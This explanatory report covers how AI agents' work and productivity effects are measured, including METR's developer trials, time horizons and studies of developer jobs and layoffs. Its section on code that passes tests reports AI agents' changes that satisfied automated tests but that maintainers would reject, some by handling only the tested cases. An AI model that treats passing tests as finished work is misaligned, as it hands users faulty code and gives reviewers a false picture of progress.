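The researchers cleaned the briefs so that each contained everything needed to do the work. Real clients often don't know what they want until they see a first version, so a freelancer asks questions, shows a draft and changes it. The agents had one attempt and were told not to ask questions. The clear briefs could make the test too easy, because somebody had already worked out what the client wanted. The lack of feedback could make it too hard, since an agent might have fixed an eight-second video if the client had been able to complain.

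The best models can now work from a vague request. The writer Ethan Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. According to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. It also drew up a marketing plan and prices. Mollick tested the model before its public release, so he could not yet know whether anyone would pay for the newsletter.

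The index also leaves out long working relationships. The freelancers in the study had done an average of 89 previous jobs on Upwork, some of them presumably for returning clients. Someone who has worked with a client for years knows which colleague has to approve a design and what went wrong last time. Transformer notes that in GDPval, models seemed to do worse in occupations that depend on building relationships over time or working out what a client really wants. The index excludes work that needs a team, so it cannot measure how well an agent would fit into one.

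Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. One project in the index asks for floor plans and a bathroom design for a flat, and the brief requires the contractor to verify every dimension on site. This makes the project suitable for a test, because a wrong measurement does no harm until somebody builds from it. In ordinary work, a freelancer who makes such a mistake may have to redo the plan unpaid or lose the good reviews that bring in new clients. If an AI agent makes the mistake, the client who accepted the plan bears the cost, unless the company that sold the agent has agreed to pay.

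## Experiments on how much AI speeds up developers

The agents in the Remote Labor Index had to deliver whole projects alone, but many programmers use AI as an assistant and remain responsible for the result. Experiments can measure whether this saves them time. METR, a US non-profit that tests what AI models can do, ran the best-known one in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced developers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's later results suggest that AI speeds developers up, but they are harder to interpret, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

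### The 2025 trial

METR recruited 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) and paid them $150 an hour. They regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

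Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. Then a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average. Many earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of code changes, which AI can inflate without anyone getting more done. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before the coin flip and then measuring the time it took.

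On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could be almost nothing or twice the estimate. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning specialists.

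The gap between what developers felt and what METR measured is better established than the slowdown itself, because the 20% time saving developers estimated is far outside METR's confidence interval. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual task times.

### What slowed the developers down

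Becker and colleagues recorded developers' screens and labelled 143 hours of the recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They spent only 4% of their time waiting for the AI, and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its work.

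The researchers then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and old, and developers said AI did worse in such code.
- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code it wrote.
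- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The researchers found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown, including weak models and developers using AI when they weren't allowed to. Only three of 54 recordings showed a developer using AI on a task randomly assigned to be done without it. Developers who used a similar editor with and without AI still slowed down by 24% with AI, so unfamiliar software does not explain the result.

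The evidence on the remaining ten was unclear. For example, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per predicted hour of work when they could use AI, so they may sometimes have built more than the task needed. Some also said working with AI took less effort. If so, they may have been willing to lose some time, and the work may have felt faster.

The programmer Simon Willison suggested in a blog post that the developers were still learning to use Cursor. More than half had never used it before, and the only one with over 50 hours of experience in it did work faster with AI. Nate Rush, who worked on the study, replied that some earlier studies had found speed-ups among people who were no more experienced with their tools. He also pointed out that developers who rely on AI for years may get worse at working without it, which would make AI appear to save more time even if it had not improved.

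Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to all programming. Developers starting a small new project, or working in code they don't know, might save a lot of time. Earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server.

### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) reported a speed-up but called the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

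| Group | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so taken alone they don't show that AI saved time. METR thinks the results understate the benefit because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

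For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves three hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no saving.

There were other problems. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI less attractive. Some developers failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long the original task had taken.

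METR concluded that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before. It based this mainly on interviews and surveys, though its first trial had shown that developers' own impressions can be badly wrong. The refusals are somewhat better evidence, since developers were turning down money to keep using AI, but they might have done so because AI makes the work more pleasant. METR is plausibly right about the direction of the change, which fits the shift from +19% to −18% among the original developers, but it says its data are very weak evidence for the size.

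### Comparing one model with another

Researchers can avoid refusals to work without AI by giving it to every participant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment, published in November, that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of their own time to make a script for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) run as fast as possible. They all had the same task, so they couldn't choose one that suited AI.

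People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison does not measure how much either model helps compared with working by hand, and it covers a single task with a measurable goal, which tends to suit AI. But it is good evidence that better models still help skilled people more, which METR's second trial could not establish.

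People still estimate AI's benefit to be much larger than measurements show. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls in October that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which had been studying the company's internal data, considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought. An individual can also get much faster without the company speeding up as much.

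METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR had no comparison group, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. However, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

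### How METR measures a time horizon

The experiments above measure how much AI helps a person. METR's time horizons measure what AI can do alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the typical time of those who succeed.
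2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and mostly automatic checks decide whether it has succeeded.
3. METR fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task for a person, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are and not how long the agent works. Agents usually take a fraction of the human time on tasks they complete.

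The choice of 50% makes a big difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes when METR first measured it in late 2025, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that k is about 0.58, which makes the curve quite flat. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, the model would still succeed about 40% of the time. The curve also gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but this extrapolates far beyond the data, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Still, it shows why "five hours" isn't the amount of work that one can hand over without checking.

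A model's reliability also varies between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who could tell which tasks it would complete would get much more out of it than its average success rate suggests.

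### From one hour to 27 hours

When METR introduced its 50% horizon measure in March 2025, the best public model's horizon was about an hour. In METR's update from 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

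Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75, doublings. Over the 20 months between the two measurements, that is one doubling every 4.2 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours. The two rates don't conflict, because the 4.2-month figure uses only two points from different sets of tasks, and small changes in either point affect it. If the starting point was 50 minutes, which was METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time is 4.0 months. Either way, progress has been much faster than the seven-month doubling time METR originally estimated for 2019 to 2025.

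The two endpoints are not strictly comparable, though. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. By May it warned that estimates above 16 hours on the set then in use were unreliable. When a model succeeds at almost every task in a set, the set can't be used to measure the limit of what the model can do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The new set includes much longer tasks, and METR had to estimate how long a person would need for some of them.

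Changing the tasks can change the measured trend even if the models stay the same. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, whereas above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent growth more impressive than the early growth, and the number of doublings only a rough measure of progress.

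These results all come from tasks that a computer can mark. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models had been improving on such work too, but AI developers can't train them on it as easily, because training by trial and error needs a quick and reliable signal of success.

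### Code that passes the tests

Even in programming, work can pass a test and still be unacceptable. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 code changes by AI agents. The changes addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark on which Cognition had tested Devin. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. All but 31 of the AI changes had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

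Maintainers sometimes disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions averaged 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke something elsewhere in the project. Others worked, but the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

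Automated tests miss such things because they only check whether certain inputs give certain outputs. A change can pass by handling only the cases that somebody thought to test. Tests are also a poor measure of whether the next programmer will understand the code, and in a project that people will maintain for years, code that is hard to understand slows down every later change.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests for one particular solution, so a different but correct solution may fail. To check for this, METR had included the 31 changes that failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected good work. On this benchmark, at least, the tests were too lenient much more often than too strict.

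METR doesn't regard the result as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Newer models do better, but their FrontierCode scores suggest the problem remains.

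### Real tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their employees' work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

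A rough extrapolation from the two October rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Some of the difference comes from how the two organisations measure time. METR's testers have never seen the code before, so they are more like new hires or freelancers than experienced staff. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. If that estimate is right, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take an insider three, and the two results are closer than they look.

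Naam thinks the gap is larger and more serious at higher reliability. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for vague or impossible requests. Extrapolating from METR's chart would suggest tasks 33 to 41 times as long, and the difference between newcomers and insiders can't explain a gap that large on its own. But Naam compared the companies' figures with a projection from a general index of AI ability, not with METR's own measurements of the same models, so the exact multiple is doubtful. His general point, that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, agrees with METR's own warnings and with Hong's tests at Epoch AI.

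### Speed, unaided work and jobs

The number of developers an employer needs depends on how much time AI saves them and how much software the employer wants. If coding takes up a share c of a developer's time and AI makes it s times faster, the developer saves a share c × (1 − 1/s) of the working day. In the studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, c ranges from 9% to 61%. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the saving is therefore between 4.5% and 30.5%. An employer who wants no more software than before could manage with 4.5% to 30.5% fewer developers. To keep all its developers busy, it would have to want between 5% and 44% more software.

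This calculation assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. METR's recordings showed that AI also adds work, because developers have to write instructions and check the results. If agents write more code, developers may have more code to read.

Time horizons are also a poor measure of whether AI can do a whole job. An agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks still needs someone to choose the tasks and find the failures. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Cost also matters. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, twice what METR paid its first group of developers for eight hours' work. The researchers evidently find it worthwhile. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their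 coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

That answer is an opinion about AI's value, and opinions can affect jobs even when they are wrong, because managers decide how many developers to hire based on what they expect AI to do. In 2025 the experts expected tasks to take nearly 40% less time with AI, but the tasks took 19% longer. A company that had hired based on that forecast would have had too few developers.

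## Developers' jobs since AI coding tools arrived

Large companies that adopted an AI coding assistant in 2023 and 2024 hired fewer programmers over the following year, with most of the drop at junior level, but they didn't lose more of their existing programmers. This is the main finding of *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), the strongest study so far of how AI affects developers' jobs. Other data also show slower growth in these jobs, especially for young people, though part of the slowdown began before the AI tools arrived.

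### An experiment that nobody planned

Simple comparisons of companies that bought AI with companies that didn't give misleading answers. Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research studied 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38% of the US programming workforce. The firms that bought early were larger and had hired more people in the boom of 2021. One before-and-after comparison suggests that AI cut their technical hiring by 10%, and another suggests that it raised their technical headcount by 7%. Both results mostly reflect the end of the boom.

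Raymond and Dillon used a natural experiment in which the dates of companies' contract reviews with GitHub substituted for random assignment. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a platform where companies store and review their code. All the firms in the study were already customers in January 2023, when GitHub launched the business version of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a developer types and answers questions about it. Buying a new tool at a large company involves lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers, so it is easiest when they are already meeting to review the GitHub contract. The review dates were set before Copilot went on sale. A firm with its review in March and a firm with its review in November should therefore have had similar hiring plans, but the first had an earlier chance to buy Copilot.

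A year after their review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month, including software, data, security and systems engineers. Because the review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, the effect on those firms must have been roughly five times as large if Copilot caused the whole difference. Using quarterly data, Raymond and Dillon estimate that those firms made 29% fewer technical hires, or about 39 a quarter instead of 55.

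The 29% estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so it includes zero. The interval for the 7.6% estimate runs from 0.4% to 14%, which barely excludes zero.

The checks on the design are more convincing. Contract reviews that took place before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, so the reviews don't simply coincide with the time of year when companies cut budgets. After the 2023 reviews, firms hired as many accountants as before, which makes a general hiring freeze unlikely. They advertised 14% fewer technical jobs, and each advert stayed up for as long as before, so they wanted fewer people and weren't just struggling to find them. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and so has an interest in the result, although it isn't obvious which result it would prefer.

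### Fewer juniors

The fall was largest for junior software engineers, at about 40%. Raymond and Dillon found no clear fall for experienced software engineers, or for the systems and infrastructure engineers who write less code.

To separate the effect of being junior from the effect of writing a lot of code, they had a language model read job descriptions from 2018 to 2022 and estimate how much of each job was coding. It estimated 47% for software engineers and 7% for systems engineers. Firms cut hiring for junior posts that were also coding-heavy, but neither trait predicted a fall on its own. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into coding-heavy roles. The estimates imply that adopting Copilot reduced this to 52%.

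One explanation is that junior engineers mostly write well-defined pieces of code that someone else specifies and checks, while senior engineers also handle design and are responsible for the result. This fits Garicano, Li and Wu's argument that automation does the most damage where an employer can cheaply split a task from the rest of the job. Experiments have often found that AI speeds up beginners the most, but that evidently didn't make companies want more of them.

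Companies also became choosier when hiring experienced engineers. New hires at this level had about 1.3 more years of experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a graduate degree. Outside hiring fell by about 13%, while internal moves did not change detectably.

Departures didn't rise noticeably, and the study's estimate rules out an increase of more than about 12%. Total technical headcount didn't change detectably either, but a year of slower hiring would have too small an effect on headcount for the study to detect. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6% fewer for a year means about 16 fewer people, or 2% of the technical workforce. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the shortfall would have to continue for about two years before it showed up clearly.

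Their employment data also end in June 2025. Until then, Copilot was mainly a tool for completing code and answering questions. The business version of Claude Code came out in August 2025 and Cursor's in October, so the study can't show what agents do to employment. Agents might take over more junior work or start to replace experienced engineers. Some firms may also have cut hiring because they expected too much of AI, and those firms might start hiring again.

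### A slump that began before ChatGPT

Technical hiring at the firms in the study fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, coincidentally the same figure as the estimated effect of Copilot. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot explains between 10% and 51% of that fall. They get the low figure by counting only the measured effect of reaching a review, and the high figure by assuming that every firm that bought Copilot reacted as strongly as the firms that bought it because of a review.

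So at least half of the slump has causes other than AI. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, just as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, started raising interest rates. That was ten months before Copilot's business launch. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. From 2022, a change in US tax law stopped companies from deducting research costs in the year they paid them, and those costs usually include developers' salaries.

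In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the monthly risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. In the groups whose tasks language models can help with most, the risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November, and then levelled off. Once the researchers allowed for interest rates, a group's exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost none of the remaining change. They also found, using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates had.

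This is good evidence that ChatGPT didn't start the slump, and a serious problem for any study that attributes everything after November 2022 to AI. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect since, because graduates who never find a first job often can't claim unemployment insurance and so are missing from the claims. The LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024. The 22 groups are also very broad, and one contains everyone from junior programmers to statisticians.

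### Workers aged 22 to 25

*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), has more recent data on young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million US employees up to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could speed up. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by 11% after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

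Older workers show no comparable gap. The fall comes from lower hiring, not more departures, as in Raymond and Dillon's study. It is largest in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, people hand whole tasks over to AI.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows that employment has fallen sharply among software developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026* (2026) puts the fall for the youngest developers at about 20% since 2024.

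Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their results count against that explanation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. When they also allow for interest rates and working from home, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of its real effect. The summary that accompanied the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

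In payroll data up to June 2026, the gap hasn't widened faster since agents became common. It grew by 15 points in the 32 months to July 2025, or about 0.5 a month, and by 4 points in the next 11 months, or just under 0.4 a month. Employers may take longer than 11 months to change their hiring, however.

### Half a million missing coders

The studies above compare firms or age groups, while Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve, study programmers as a whole in *AI and Coder Employment*. They define coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill. When ChatGPT came out, there were about 5.7 million coders, or 3.7% of US employment. That number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since.

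Some of the slowdown comes from weak growth in the industries that employ coders. To remove this effect, Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same proportion of them on its staff. Since ChatGPT's release, actual coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than this estimate. Over three years, that amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than expected (5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³)).

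They tested the method on older cases, including US bank tellers. Banks employed about as many tellers after cash machines spread as before, but banking grew a great deal in that time. If tellers had kept their share of its workforce, there would have been far more of them. People often cite the steady number of tellers as proof that automation is harmless, but an occupation can lose a lot of work to machines without shrinking.

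Crane and Soto don't say that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many would-be coders took other jobs, some of which may now involve programming. The tax change is hard to rule out as a cause because it affected developers in particular. The gap between actual and expected employment widened mainly from mid-2024, which is consistent with an effect of AI, but a statistical test for sudden changes identifies one in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

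The number of coders has kept growing, but it has fallen relative to the estimate of what it would otherwise have been. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* wrongly describes this as programmer employment still falling by about three points a year after the adjustment.

### 1.7 million developers or 2.5 million

The economist James Bessen is more optimistic. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), he counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Other writers put the total at about 1.7 million.

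The figures come from two government surveys. The higher one matches the household survey, which asks people what work they do and includes the self-employed. The lower one comes from a survey of employers, which counts staff by occupation. It leaves out the self-employed and combines three years of responses, so it reflects changes slowly. The surveys may also classify the same worker differently, since someone who calls herself a software developer may be a systems analyst in her employer's records. Crane and Soto think the employer survey is probably more accurate, because its sample is larger and firms know better which industry they belong to. Either survey can be used to follow a trend, but comparing an old figure from one with a new figure from the other would show a false gain or loss of 800,000 developers.

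The household survey also seems to give two different growth rates. Bessen's count of developers grew by almost a fifth in a little over three years, while Crane and Soto's count of coders, a broader group, grew by about 3%. If both are right, the other occupations in the broader group, such as programmers and web developers, lost around 200,000 people in total. Some of those people may be doing the same work under the title of developer, so Bessen's 400,000 probably overstates the number of new jobs.

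According to IBTimes Australia, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects the number of computer programmers to fall by 7% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation, but expects the number of software developers to grow. The BLS defines programmers as people who write code to specifications and developers as people who design the software. In 2022 there were about a fifth as many programmers as developers, so a 1.5% increase in developers would offset the loss of programmers.

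US job adverts for software developers have recovered somewhat. The job site Indeed's index of these adverts, set at 100 in February 2020, peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and was back at 78.1 in October 2026. It has risen 28% from its low point, over roughly the period in which coding agents became common, but is still two-thirds below its peak. Extern counted about 174,000 adverts for software engineers in October, up from 139,000 in July.

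A report by Indeed and Glassdoor found that adverts for senior jobs had risen 19% since January 2022, while those for entry-level jobs had fallen about 4%. These figures must cover more than software, because software adverts overall are far below their early 2022 level. Adverts are also becoming a weaker guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention research suggesting that AI leads employers to post jobs they are less serious about filling.

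### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The layoff figures in the news mostly come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Through October 2026, employers had blamed AI for 121,401 cuts, about a fifth of all announced cuts and more than twice the 54,836 blamed on AI in all of 2025. They blamed AI for another 20,992 in November, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), bringing the total to 142,393.

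Some of these planned cuts will take years or never happen. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut the staff who make and deliver its products by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Nobody checks whether the reasons companies give for cuts are the real ones.

The count also covers every industry. Employers blamed AI for 40% of the cuts they announced in May, 3% in October and 28% in November, and the technology can't have changed that much from month to month. Much of the November figure came from consumer goods companies and insurers, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so it is weak evidence about developers. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in the first eleven months, 16% more than a year earlier, but that total covers all their staff and every reason for cutting jobs. Announced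 cuts across the economy were down 41%.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor examined several of the best-known layoffs linked to AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who resigned after the layoffs said she had seen very limited gains from AI.

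Snap, which makes Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive mainly cited AI and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding savings, and Snap has made a loss every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the cuts were in the augmented reality division and covered many kinds of job. If AI had been doing programmers' work, one would expect Snap to have cut programmers throughout the company. In May many reports linked 3,000 job cuts at the software company Intuit to AI, although its chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

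In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial problems. In another, of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% said they had made large job cuts because they expected AI to do the work, and only 2% said they had done so because AI was already doing it.

Since March 2025, the form that companies must file before a mass layoff in New York state has included a box to tick if AI is a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected in that period, or about 0.2%.

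Employers blame AI for a fifth of the job cuts they announce publicly but only 0.2% of those they report to New York's labour department. Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role to investors, and they may also want to avoid a regulator's attention. For developers, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because Raymond and Dillon found no rise in departures at firms that adopted Copilot. But neither figure includes people whom companies never hired, and the studies find AI's effect in reduced hiring.

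Some companies cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work. These cuts count as replacement only if AI does the work afterwards, though the workers lose their jobs either way. In April, Andy Challenger, of the firm that publishes the count, pointed out that companies may also be moving the money for some jobs into AI even where it isn't doing the work.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor compare software work to a sandwich. Deciding and delivering are the bread, and executing, which includes writing the code, is the filling. They argue that AI shrinks only the filling. For example, a developer who adds online payments to a shop's website has to find out what should happen when a card payment goes through but the order fails, and somebody has to take the call when a customer pays twice. Both tasks require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers,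 and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better models alone will overcome this.

Faster coding can raise a developer's output only so far, because the rest of the job still takes time. If coding takes up a share c of working time and AI makes it instant, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − c). Narayanan and Kapoor cite a range of 9% to 61% for coding's share of working time, which gives a maximum factor of between 1.1 and 2.6. The percentage of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the number of developers a company needs. At the lower end of the range, AI could write all of the code and raise output by only 10%.

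Employers also seem to be rewriting jobs. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, the adverts listed fewer tasks that AI can speed up. About half of the change came from employers advertising different jobs, and about 39% from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. The study covers all occupations, not just developers, and used a language model to judge which tasks AI can speed up. But it shows why counting jobs by title can miss a good deal of change.

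### More software, more developers

A large rise in output per developer need not reduce the number of developers, because cheaper software may lead people to buy more of it. Bessen's main example is cloth. During the 19th century, machines removed most of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, and the price fell sharply. People who had owned very little clothing bought more, and the number of textile workers grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer increased sales much, and employment fell.

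The number of developers needed equals the amount of software people buy divided by the output of each developer. If output per developer rises by 40% and people buy 50% more software, the number of developers needed rises by about 7% (1.5 / 1.4 ≈ 1.07). If people buy only 20% more, it falls by about 14%.

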